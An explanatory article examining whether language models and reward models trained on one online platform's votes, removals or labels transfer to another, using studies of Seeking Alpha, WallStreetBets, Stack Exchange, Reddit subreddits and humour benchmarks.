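# Do language models transfer between online platforms with different rules and rewards? What transfer tests show about what a model has learned

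## Platform rules, and what a transfer test measures

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to write, sort or score other text. Online communities supply much of that text, along with many of the answers a model learns to predict, such as which comment drew votes or which post a moderator deleted. A transfer test checks whether what a model learned from one community still works on another. Researchers train the model on posts from one site, run it on posts from a second, and compare its scores with those of a model trained on the second site. The two sites nearly always have different rules, so a model may score poorly because it failed to learn something or because the two communities want different things.

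Platform rules can differ widely, even between two investment forums. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of two such forums and links AI-written posts to different market outcomes on each. Seeking Alpha, founded in 2004, publishes stock research by outside contributors. A team of more than 60 editors reviews every article and returns it with comments until it meets the site's standard, usually within 10 to 24 hours on weekdays. Contributors must disclose any holdings in the companies they cover and any business ties to those companies. They may publish under a pseudonym, but they must privately give the site their real identity and may not have multiple accounts. The site pays them a fixed sum per article plus an amount that depends on views by paying subscribers.

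WallStreetBets is a forum on the discussion site Reddit with a reputation for crude jokes and very risky trades. Posts appear immediately, without review. Users can stay anonymous and have more than one account. The forum does not pay for posts, but authors earn recognition and karma, a score that rises when other users upvote their posts.

### Disclosure, moderation and reward

A platform's *incentive regime* is its rules on what contributors must disclose, what gets removed, and what earns money, votes or standing. Each kind of rule shapes the data that a model later learns from.

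Disclosure rules cover what authors must reveal about themselves and their interests. WallStreetBets has such rules too. Boylston, Palacios and Tassev (2021) spent more than 180 hours observing and taking part in the forum in early 2020, and interviewed 13 users. Their paper, *WallStreetBets*, describes a custom known as "positions or ban": anyone who recommends a trade without proof of having made it is ridiculed and faces calls for a ban. Some of the forum's post tags, or "flairs", also require a minimum stake. According to Hirshleifer and colleagues, a post with the YOLO flair needs at least $10,000 at risk in options or $25,000 in shares. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) notes that misusing the important flairs can lead to a permanent ban. Both forums therefore push authors to show what they own. On WallStreetBets the proof is typically a screenshot, which a text-only model cannot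 read.

Rules about identity affect who writes and whether a bad record follows them. Joshua Mitts, a law professor, found that pseudonymous authors exploited readers' trust and switched identities once they lost credibility with the market. Fortune's *Under fire popular stock site makes changes* (2014) reported that Seeking Alpha would monitor IP addresses and run more background checks to stop people from using several pseudonyms, after criticism over articles by authors who were paid to promote stocks. Reddit forbids ban evasion across its site, but the founder of WallStreetBets told Boylston and colleagues that the forum's moderators did not mind if a banned user came back under a new name. An author's track record is therefore probably a more reliable input for a model on Seeking Alpha than on WallStreetBets, where a banned user can return with an account that has no history.

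Moderation rules determine which texts remain in a platform's archive. Seeking Alpha's public archive holds only accepted articles. Editors' feedback helped shape their wording, and outside researchers never see the rejected drafts. The WallStreetBets archive is also filtered, but later in the process. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)* describes a site-wide policy and additional rules that each community's moderators write and enforce. By Reddit's count, moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments across the site in the second half of 2025, and automated systems handled 68.6% of those removals. When one of the WallStreetBets researchers tried to post two memes, the forum's automatic filter removed both. Moderators once switched that filter off as a prank, and low-quality posts flooded in until users begged for it back.

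Removals also only roughly reflect a forum's written rules. Boylston and colleagues found uneven enforcement on WallStreetBets, and the founder defended banning people for asking stupid questions. A model that learns to predict removals there learns the moderators' preferences as well as the written rules.

A change in a platform's policy can alter its texts within months. Hirshleifer and colleagues ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets. On Seeking Alpha, the average probability that AI had written an article rose from nearly zero in November 2022 to a peak of 13.7% in late 2023, then fell. They attribute the fall to a new policy that discouraged such articles. On WallStreetBets, the average reached 7.1% by the end of 2024. Two samples of Seeking Alpha articles taken a year apart may therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with stocks.

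A platform's reward rules set what counts as success there, and a change at Seeking Alpha came close to an experiment on their effects. In January 2011 the site began to pay authors $10 per 1,000 page views for exclusive articles. *Monetary Incentive and Stock Opinions on Social Media* (Chen, Hu and Huang, 2019) compared 141 existing contributors who took the money with 241 who did not, over the two years before and the two years after. Paid authors increased their output by 68.8% relative to the others, or by 43.2% after the two groups were matched on observable traits. They covered more companies and industries, and their articles drew 28.6% more comments, but their predictions of stock returns did not change in accuracy. Authors chose whether to join, and matching cannot remove every difference behind that choice, but it is plausible that paying for views brought the site more articles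 that people wanted to discuss.

WallStreetBets has no equivalent, although some Reddit users can earn money from their posts. Engadget's *Reddit turns top contributors' Reddit Gold into real-world money* describes a program that pays eligible users 90 cents or more for each "gold" award their posts receive.

### The transfer gap and the two kinds of shift

In a transfer test, researchers train a model on texts from one platform, the *source platform*, and then test it on a different one, the *target platform*. For example, they might train it on Seeking Alpha articles and test it on WallStreetBets.

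The *transfer gap* compares two models on the target platform, one trained there and one trained on the same amount of data from the source platform. It is the first model's score minus the second's. In an invented example, a model trained on 10,000 WallStreetBets posts scores 0.80 on new WallStreetBets posts, and a model trained on 10,000 Seeking Alpha articles scores 0.65 on them, so the gap is 0.15. A more common calculation takes the Seeking Alpha model's score on new Seeking Alpha articles, say 0.85, and subtracts its score on WallStreetBets posts, which gives a drop of 0.20. Part of that drop may be because WallStreetBets posts are harder for any model to predict. A gap near zero doesn't always show transfer, because the gap is also zero when both models do no better than guessing.

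What a model carries from one platform to another depends on the features it relies on. A *portable signal* is a feature of a text that predicts the outcome in the same way on many platforms. Cash-flow analysis would be a portable signal if posts containing it tended to precede higher returns on both WallStreetBets and Seeking Alpha. A *platform-specific cue* predicts the outcome on one platform but predicts it differently or not at all on another. For example, a YOLO flair might predict upvotes on WallStreetBets, but Seeking Alpha has no such tag.

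Real data contain both patterns that change between platforms and patterns that hold across them. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed over 10 million posts with news links from seven social platforms in January 2024. They compared each user's posts with that user's other posts, so that famous accounts would not distort the result. Links to conservative outlets drew more likes and reshares on platforms where most of the news leaned conservative, and links to liberal outlets did better where most of it leaned liberal. A model that learned the effect of political lean on one platform could therefore get the direction wrong on another. On all seven platforms, however, a user's links to lower-quality outlets drew more engagement than their links to higher-quality ones. This effect was small, with a difference of roughly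 7% between the lowest- and highest-quality sites.

Two kinds of difference between platforms can cause a gap. Let *x* be a text and *y* its label, the correct answer for the model to predict. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of texts, *p(x)*, differs between platforms, but the chance of each label given the text, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. For example, Seeking Alpha articles use formal prose and WallStreetBets posts use slang, but hired readers asked to mark each text as optimistic or pessimistic about a stock would mark a given paragraph the same way on either platform. Texts can differ between platforms even when they share a topic. *Incentives of platform design* (Wallin, 2025) compared nine conversations about a single documentary and found combative debate on the anonymous forum 4chan, but more approval-seeking exchanges on Twitter and YouTube.

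Under *conditional shift*, *p(y|x)* itself differs, so the same text would get a different label on the two platforms. Seeking Alpha's editors look for cautious, sober investment advice, but Boylston and colleagues observed that WallStreetBets users tend to mock such advice and tell its author to go back to a more serious forum. More training text from Seeking Alpha would not fix this, because each extra article would reinforce the wrong label for WallStreetBets. The two shifts often occur together, and a formula can split a drop in performance between them.

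### Accuracy, AUROC and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so 70 correct answers on 100 posts give 0.70. It is misleading when most posts have the same correct answer. If moderators leave up 90 posts in every 100, a model that always answers "stays up" gets 0.90 without having learned anything, and its score will fall on a stricter forum simply because fewer posts stay up there.

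AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model scores two removed posts 0.9 and 0.4 for risk of removal, and two surviving posts 0.6 and 0.2. The removed post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a removed and a surviving post, so the AUROC is 0.75.

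The Brier score suits models that output probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 that a stock will rise scores 0.04 if it rises and 0.64 if it falls. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the subtraction in the transfer gap must be reversed.

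These measures can give conflicting results for the same transfer. A model trained on a lenient forum may keep its AUROC on a strict one because it still ranks posts correctly, but every probability it gives may be too low, which would worsen its Brier score.

### Who or what supplies the right answer

*Label origin* is where the correct answer comes from. The source can be the platform itself, as with votes and removals; hired annotators, who apply the researchers' written instructions to texts from both platforms; or the outside world, as with an election result or a stock return. Label origin affects how to interpret a transfer gap. WallStreetBets users vote under the forum's rules on posts that its moderators left up, so a model trained on Seeking Alpha could judge those posts well as investment research and still fail to predict the votes. A stock return is the same whichever forum's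 users discussed the company. Annotators can apply one standard to both forums, but it may match neither community's own.

The Seeking Alpha payment study shows how much this choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Paid authors' articles drew more comments from the platform's users, but they did not do better when judged by later returns. A researcher who had only the comment counts could easily have concluded that paying authors had improved their analysis.

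Labels based on real-world outcomes have their own problems. One is that somebody has to decide what an author predicted before checking it against the market. Chen and colleagues did this by counting negative words. They classed an article as optimistic if its share of negative words was below the median, then checked that reading against the stock's return over the next three months, relative to a benchmark. The method is reasonable for Seeking Alpha's prose but looks much riskier on WallStreetBets, where users insult one another as a form of praise.

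The return also depends partly on the forum. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) found that the site's recommendations can substantially affect trading, so some articles may help cause the price move that later makes them look right.

The link between text and outcome can also change when the label comes from events in the world, such as stock returns. *Place Your Bets*, a study of research posts on WallStreetBets, found that the posts' recommendations predicted returns before the GameStop short squeeze of January 2021, but not afterwards. In the squeeze, a rush of buying forced investors who had bet against the company to buy its shares at soaring prices. Far more of the later posts dealt with attention-grabbing stocks or with buying pressure, and the decline in predictive power was concentrated in those posts. Testing a model trained on the 2020 posts on posts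 from a year later would have been something like a transfer test, even though the forum and the kind of label had stayed the same.

### What could explain a result

If a model trained on Seeking Alpha does nearly as well on WallStreetBets as a model trained there, it may have learned some quality of argument or evidence that goes with the outcome on both forums. If it does much worse, the reason could be that it learned what Seeking Alpha's editors and subscribers want, and WallStreetBets users want something else. Or it may have learned superficial features of Seeking Alpha posts, such as the standard wording of a disclosure statement or the length of an edited article, which correlate with the right answer there but are missing or uninformative elsewhere.

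The remaining explanation is that the comparison is uneven. One model may have had more training data, or posts from a calmer year. Publication delays can also differ. A WallStreetBets post appears as soon as its author finishes it, while a Seeking Alpha article written at the same hour may come out a day later, after the price has moved.

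## The case that votes teach models something general

On this view, people on different forums largely agree that a good answer is correct, clear and relevant. Votes are a poor measure of that agreement. An early answer can collect more votes than a better one posted later, a joke can beat an explanation, and most answers get few votes. But these errors vary from thread to thread, so a model trained on millions of votes should do best by learning what well-liked answers have in common. If that is right, a model trained on one forum's votes should predict the choices of people who have never visited it. The forum's subject should matter little, and more votes should improve the predictions.

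Researchers test this with a *preference model*, also called a reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. AI developers use such models to grade a chatbot's answers during training. The training data usually come from people paid to compare answers, which is slow and expensive, whereas forums have millions of votes.

### A head start from public votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early attempt to use those votes in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They added a stage, which they called *preference-model pre-training*, between a model's ordinary training on text and its final training on a small set of comparisons.

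They built pairs of better and worse texts from three sites. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer boards, they scored each answer as the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scored 4, and an unaccepted answer with 1 upvote scored 1. They paired answers to the same question that had different scores, which gave 5.8 million pairs. From Reddit communities that they thought had good data, they took pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment and counted the one with more upvotes as better, which gave 1.1 million pairs. Wikipedia has no votes, so they found edits that undid suspected vandalism and treated the restored text as better, which gave 1.4 million pairs.

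The final training and testing used tasks that had little in common with these sites, such as judging summaries, picking the sensible ending to a passage, and answering questions about ethics. When the final training used only 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Data from each of the three sites helped when used alone.

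Only the combination of comparing texts and imitating the better one helped consistently, so more training on text does not by itself explain the gain. When Askell and colleagues trained a model only to imitate the better text in each pair, it did about as well as a model that had skipped the stage. Training only on comparisons helped when final training data were very scarce, but with more data the model fell behind one that had skipped the stage. The researchers suspected that comparisons alone teach trivial features, such as length, and that imitation pushes the model toward the substance of the language.

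They also found that a forum's exact ranking of answers transferred less well than a rough division into good and bad. Converting each ranked pair into two separate judgements, one answer good and the other bad, raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs of final training data and by 2 points with 5,000. They attributed this to a model having to unlearn part of one site's ranking when it is trained on another's. To check this, they gave 676 letter pairs an arbitrary order, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then retrained them on the original. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the models needed, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no earlier training. So models may mainly carry over a coarse sense of good and bad from forum votes, while much of the fine ordering is specific to each site.

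All these models had some training on the target task before the test. A few hundred examples could have corrected whatever the forums had taught them wrongly, so the experiments show that forum training gives a useful head start, but they don't establish that the forums and the target task share a standard.

### From votes to a score

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) skipped the final training and tested forum-trained models directly. Most of the team works on Qwen, Alibaba's language models. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and scored each answer by its upvotes minus its downvotes. On Stack Exchange, acceptance by the person who asked counted as one more upvote. They then drew two answers to the same post at random and, if the scores differed, counted the higher-scoring one as preferred.

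Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with different vote margins and found no consistent relationship between margin and performance. Training on narrow wins, with margins of one or two votes, gave a lower score on one benchmark (79.9, against 84 to 86 for wider margins) but the highest score on another.

The model learns from these pairs through the *Bradley-Terry loss*, named after the authors of a 1952 statistical paper. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the difference between two scores determines a probability:

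P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that voters prefer A is 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer voters preferred. It is 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

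The formula assumes that a single number per answer can account for every comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when it can't, the target of training is the closest single-score approximation to the real preferences, with the most weight on the pairs that people compare most often. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these preferences. If people compare every pair equally often, the best approximation gives all three answers the same score, even though voters have a clear preference in every pair.

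A model trained on the pooled votes of many communities will produce one scale of quality whether or not the voters share one. Evidence that they agree therefore has to come from how well the model's scores predict other people's choices, not from the scale itself.

### Three forums and a mathematics board

Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum, and tested them on five benchmarks that do not come from the forums. PPE-Human contains choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. PPE-Objective has questions with checkable answers, many in mathematics, science and coding. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, which people checked. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, safety, and reasoning or coding, and include deliberately flawed answers. Scores are percentages of pairs judged correctly,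 and guessing gives 50. Each column heading shows which votes a model was trained on, except the last, which is for ArmoRM, a published preference model used for reference.

| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
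| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The best evidence that votes teach models something general is that every model trained on a forum's votes beat chance on all five benchmarks, and the Stack Exchange model beat ArmoRM on two of them. At least some of what voters reward therefore carries over beyond their own forum.

The team also trained a separate model on each of four sources and tested it on the other three. The sources were Stack Exchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2, which is a set of comparisons by trained annotators. Of the forum models, the one trained on Stack Exchange transferred best. HelpSteer2 has only about 7,000 comparisons, so its model can't be compared fairly with the forum models.

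More surprisingly, a model that had seen votes only on answers from the mathematics board did almost as well at predicting general preferences as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Training on Stack Overflow, the programming board, gave similar results, as did training on the remaining 170 or so boards combined. Wang and colleagues concluded that human preferences do not depend on the subject.

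That conclusion goes a little too far, because all these boards belong to one network and share a voting system and an acceptance mark. The experiment changed the topic but kept most of the incentives the same. Still, changing the topic within Stack Exchange moved the RewardBench score by 2.4 points at most, while changing the forum moved it by 7 to 15 points. Topic alone probably doesn't explain why Stack Exchange did better, although Reddit covers subjects that are further from mathematics than anything on Stack Exchange.

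Several other explanations remain, because the forums have different voters, moderators and rewards for a popular answer. Only the Stack Exchange labels include the asker's own verdict, and Reddit pools communities that approve of different things. Wang and colleagues noticed that Stack Exchange has few very short replies and suggested that strict moderation removes those without substance. That may well be part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of moderation from that of the other differences. The results also depend on the benchmark. Two of RM-Bench's four areas are code and mathematics, which suits Stack Exchange. Reddit beat Quora by 8 points on RewardBench but lost to it by almost 7 on RMB.

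In another experiment, the team ran the Quora pairs through an existing Qwen reward model and removed those where it gave the answer with fewer votes a higher score. A model trained on the remaining pairs scored 85.4 on RewardBench, up from 69.0 and slightly above the Stack Exchange result. This improvement does not show that Quora votes contain a shared standard hidden under noise, because the filter keeps only the votes that agree with the reward model. Even if Quora's users had voted at random, the remaining pairs would still have taught the new model the old one's preferences.

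The same problem affects the discarded pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained models on pairs that the filter had rejected, the models learned reversed preferences and scored as low as 15.8 on RewardBench. They took this as a reason to treat such votes as genuine preferences rather than noise. But random votes sorted by the same filter would also come out reversed, so the result doesn't show which they are.

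### What more votes improved

The team chose Stack Exchange, built about 15 million pairs from it, and trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training.

On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as a fluent reply that misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more votes at every model size. The largest model also improved on every test with a verifiable answer. The middle one improved slightly on two of these tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, including a test of graduate-level science, and the smallest improved on none. On subjective tests, where the label is somebody's preference, more votes did not help at any size.

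This is some evidence against the general view, since the subjective tests come closest to measuring what people like. Scores improved mostly on tests of correctness. Stack Exchange votes may teach a model to recognise errors and correct solutions, and this ability may be what transfers.

Wang and colleagues attributed part of the problem to style. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose on the short winners and held steady on the long ones, so the model came to rely less on length. The labels from Chatbot Arena's visitors and from GPT-4 depended partly on length and formatting, so a model that ignored these features scored lower.

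The evidence only partly supports this. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but extra training data didn't help. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines, the adjustment hardly changed the results, and more votes didn't help either. The team left the question open, but suspected that forum voters and the people or models behind the subjective tests still differ in some of their preferences.

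A further experiment shows how much the judge's instructions can matter. The preference model chose the best of 256 answers to each question, and an AI judge graded its choices. The judge's instructions in the Arena Hard benchmark are to look for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, while those in Alpaca Eval are only to look for the best output from a human perspective. The largest model's choices kept improving on Arena Hard until about 10 million training pairs, but were best on Alpaca Eval at 0.6 million. Alpaca Eval's grades closely followed answer length unless the benchmark corrected for it.

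Forum votes were more consistently useful as a starting point, as they had been for Askell and colleagues. With style taken into account, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored 60.8 on RM-Bench's coding questions, and one first trained on the forum votes scored 69.3. The gain was smaller on the choices of Chatbot Arena's visitors, from 64.8 to 66.7. It shrank to less than a point when the final training set had 800,000 pairs instead of 7,000.

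*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that collecting more pairs from everywhere is not enough. The project trained a separate model on each of nearly all the popular public preference datasets, and another on all of them together. None did better than a model trained on the project's own curated mixture. This might be because the datasets disagree with one another, or only because some were carelessly made.

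### When the judges change

A preference model can still work when the text changes but the voters stay the same. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained models on votes from three Reddit communities for legal advice, science questions and simple explanations. On noisy text from the same communities, the models were right 71%, 63% and 67% of the time, against about 55% for a model without that training. This is close to pure covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answers do not. Testing with different voters is harder because the right answers may change too.

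Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study of *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This setup simulates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team used three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. They split each training set in half, trained a small "teacher" on the real labels in one half, and used it to label the other half for a "student" with 8 billion parameters. They then tested the student on its own dataset and, with no further training, on the other two in its category. For comparison, they trained models of the same size as the student on real labels.

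Even the models trained on real labels were less accurate on other datasets. One based on Meta's Llama and trained on HelpSteer3, a newer set of human comparisons, scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a model trained on that data scored 72.6%. The gap was much smaller on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. The HelpSteer3 model scored 73.5% there, and a model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.3%.

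Across all pairings, models trained on another dataset's real labels scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the target dataset. Using a weak teacher's labels with the standard method widened the gap by only 1.2 points, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than from the teacher.

With the standard method, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, tied in one, and lost the other by 0.04 points, although the paper's title suggests that students' gains over their teachers disappear on new data. The gains were uneven. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset and by 1.5 points on the Anthropic data, but its accuracy on the Anthropic data was only 54.4%, not much above guessing.

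Le and colleagues then penalised the student when its internal representations moved too far from those of the original model, which raised the 54.4% to 61.2%. The penalty did not work everywhere. A Qwen-based student trained on HelpSteer3 slightly beat its teacher on that dataset but scored 2.6 points below it on the Anthropic data. They concluded that this method can't remove every mismatch between the preferences in two datasets.

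These numbers don't measure transfer alone. The Anthropic training set is more than six times the size of HelpSteer3's, and the datasets also differ in their questions, writing style and labelling rules, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data, which would make it easy to tell which dataset a text came from. None of the labels are forum votes, either. The study gives reason for caution about changing judges in general, but little evidence about any platform's rules.

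Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because they tend to score answers as if everyone had the same preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,097 cases in which the right answer depends on how the request is worded. The best of 24 leading reward models picked the right answer from the candidates only 49.3% of the time. A high score on RewardBench may therefore reveal little about how a model handles people with different preferences.

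One test that does include forum votes uses jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used Reddit votes on jokes, judgements by raters hired through the company Scale AI, and choices by visitors to Humor Arena, a site they built to compare AI-written one-liners. A language model compared the two jokes in each pair on 17 features, such as wordplay or a clear punchline, and a simple regression estimated how much each feature counted with each audience. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version got right.

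| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on hired raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Hired raters | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The raters' model got 72% of the Reddit pairs right, so the two audiences must share some taste. The Reddit model had the highest score of all on its own platform but was barely better than guessing anywhere else. It should have done better with the raters if Reddit votes were only a noisy measure of a shared sense of humour. It seems to have relied on whatever wins votes on Reddit in particular, even though the votes also reflected some of that shared taste.

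The comparison is uneven because the models learned from different kinds of jokes. AI models wrote all the jokes in Humor Arena, and the Reddit model may have failed there partly because it had learned from jokes that people wrote. The raters had judged both kinds, which may be why the model trained on their ratings transferred best.

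## The case that communities reward and remove different things

A model that fails on a new community may have learned the first one's standards correctly. Suppose readers of a joke forum upvote 80% of puns, while readers of a history forum upvote 10%. A model trained on the joke forum should predict that a pun will do well, but on the history forum that prediction will be wrong nine times in ten. If most failed transfers are like this, a large transfer gap mainly reflects how much the two communities disagree, and a better model would not have found a general standard.

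The Stack Exchange results are compatible with this view. A model may have learned almost as much about general preferences from votes on the mathematics board as from votes across the whole network because people visit all those boards for correct answers. Transfer should be harder between communities with different purposes.

Reddit is the best place to check whether communities reward and remove different things, because its communities, called subreddits, share one interface and voting system but have different rules, moderators and voters. If a model trained on one subreddit, r/science, fails on another, r/movies, the site's design can't be the reason, although the topic or the users could be.

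Some evidence suggests that subreddits approve of different things. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half written in 2016 and half in 2022, with up to three keywords explaining each comment's success. They merged the keywords into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Only humor, relatability and conciseness appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits in 2016, and only humor and relatability did in 2022. Existing software for measuring politeness, support and agreement missed 82% of the values on average.

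The list probably overstates the differences. With only 100 comments per subreddit per year, a value that a community holds but rarely expresses could easily be missing from the sample. The keywords are also GPT-4o's guesses about why people voted as they did. Two annotators who checked a sample agreed that 77% of the values were present in the comments, but they couldn't check whether those values were the reason for the votes.

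### Predicting votes in 15 communities

A more direct approach is to train models on each community's votes and see whether local training helps. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. The dataset excluded very short comments, comments by moderators or likely bots, and any that moderators or authors had deleted.

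Within each subreddit, they ranked comments by score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Comments above the 95th percentile counted as high approval and those below the 70th as low. They discarded the comments in between and drew 2,500 high-approval and 2,500 low-approval comments from each subreddit. Because the cut-offs are relative to each subreddit, the same score could count as high in a small community and low in a large one.

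They then compared *local* models, each trained on one subreddit, with *pooled* models trained on all 15. Logistic regression and XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) used computed features of each comment, such as its sentiment, toxicity and readability. BERT and ModernBERT, which are language models, also used the comment's text. The table gives AUROC, with the local figures averaged over the 15 subreddits.

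| Method | Local | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| XGBoost | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ModernBERT | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Goyal and colleagues concluded that quality is not universal, and that a single reward model for a whole platform may be inherently limited. Local training did better than pooled training with every method, but by only 0.01 for the strongest models. That small gap is equally consistent with the opposing view that votes in all 15 communities mostly reflect one shared standard, since a pooled model should then do about as well as a local one.

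The small difference doesn't establish a shared standard either. ModernBERT can often tell from the wording that a comment comes from a gaming forum, so one pooled model could learn 15 separate standards and apply the right one. Logistic regression gives each feature the same weight in every community, which may be why pooling hurt it more. The pooled model also learned from about 60,000 comments, including the roughly 4,000 used for each local model. The other 56,000 apparently added little, as one would expect if communities disagree, but 4,000 comments may also be enough to learn a shared standard.

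The pooled model was trained on thousands of comments from every subreddit in the test, so it was not tested on an unfamiliar community either. To measure transfer, the team would have had to leave one subreddit out of training and test on it. The nearest the study comes to such a test is with DialogRPT, an older model that other researchers had trained to predict scores on Reddit in general. It reached 0.59 without any training on the study's samples. Some of its shortfall may be due to its age.

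The features that the XGBoost models relied on are better evidence that the communities disagree. The team used SHAP to estimate how far each feature raised or lowered each prediction, then averaged the results by topic. Supportive and polite language raised predictions in the advice communities (+0.121 on average) but lowered them in gaming (−0.056) and science (−0.048). Words like "I" and "me" raised them in advice (+0.098) and lowered them in science (−0.070). Readable writing, however, had a broadly positive effect. These averages are a rough guide to what voters like, but they also depend on how common a feature is in each community, so a negative figure doesn't prove that a politer comment would have done worse.

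Avoiding abuse is also not the same as winning approval. When the team used low toxicity to predict approval, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. So in these communities, more toxic comments were, if anything, a little more likely to be popular.

Changing the cut-off changed the scores but not the order of the methods. Local ModernBERT's score rose to 0.79 when high approval meant the top 1% and fell to 0.70 when it meant the top 10%. The task would presumably be harder still with the middling comments put back in. All the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so the results describe what those communities liked roughly a decade ago.

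### Predicting removals in unfamiliar communities

Removals allow a cleaner comparison because researchers have tested models on subreddits the models were not trained on. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used 5,000 removed and 5,000 surviving comments from each of 15 subreddits to train versions of three small language models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo) for each subreddit. Each model received a comment, the preceding comment and the subreddit's rules, and classified the comment as undesirable or not.

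On the subreddits they were trained on, the Mistral models were right 77.9% of the time on average, the Gemma models 77.2% and the Llama models 72.5%. GPT-4o, which had no such training, was right 65.8% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models were tested on other subreddits. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on the three target subreddits that the team examined most closely. The first column gives the range across the three kinds of model.

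| Target | Trained on the target | Trained elsewhere, average | Trained elsewhere, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 71–75 | 58 | 65 |
| r/IAmA | 76–80 | 64 | 75 |
| r/movies | 81–85 | 69 | 80 |

Since the training sets were about the same size, subtracting the second column from the first roughly gives the transfer gap. The average gap is about 14 or 15 points on all three targets. Models from other communities averaged only 58% on r/askscience, where guessing gets 50%. That low score alone doesn't show that r/askscience has the most unusual standards, because models trained on it also scored low there.

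These gaps are much larger than VASTU's difference between local and pooled training, and they are the best evidence in this group of studies that moderators' standards differ. Still, some models did well on subreddits they weren't trained on. Models trained on r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals, and on the basketball forum r/nba reached 80% on r/movies, almost as good as models trained there. On r/AskReddit, the Llama and Gemma models trained on ten other subreddits did better than the ones trained on r/AskReddit. Its moderators' decisions may be so inconsistent that a model learns more from those of other subreddits' moderators.

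The test also had a flaw that could have widened the gap. When Zhan and colleagues moved a model to a new subreddit, they kept the old subreddit's rules in the prompt because they assumed the new one's rules would be unavailable. A model trained on r/nba therefore judged science answers with r/nba's rules in its prompt, and some of its mistakes may have come from following those rules.

Models did not reliably transfer better between subreddits with similar rules. Across 15 target subreddits and three models, the team found a significant positive correlation between rule similarity and transfer in only 2 of 45 cases, about what chance would produce. Similarity of descriptions also correlated with transfer in only 2 cases, and relative size in none. If communities remove different things, their written rules are a poor guide to the differences.

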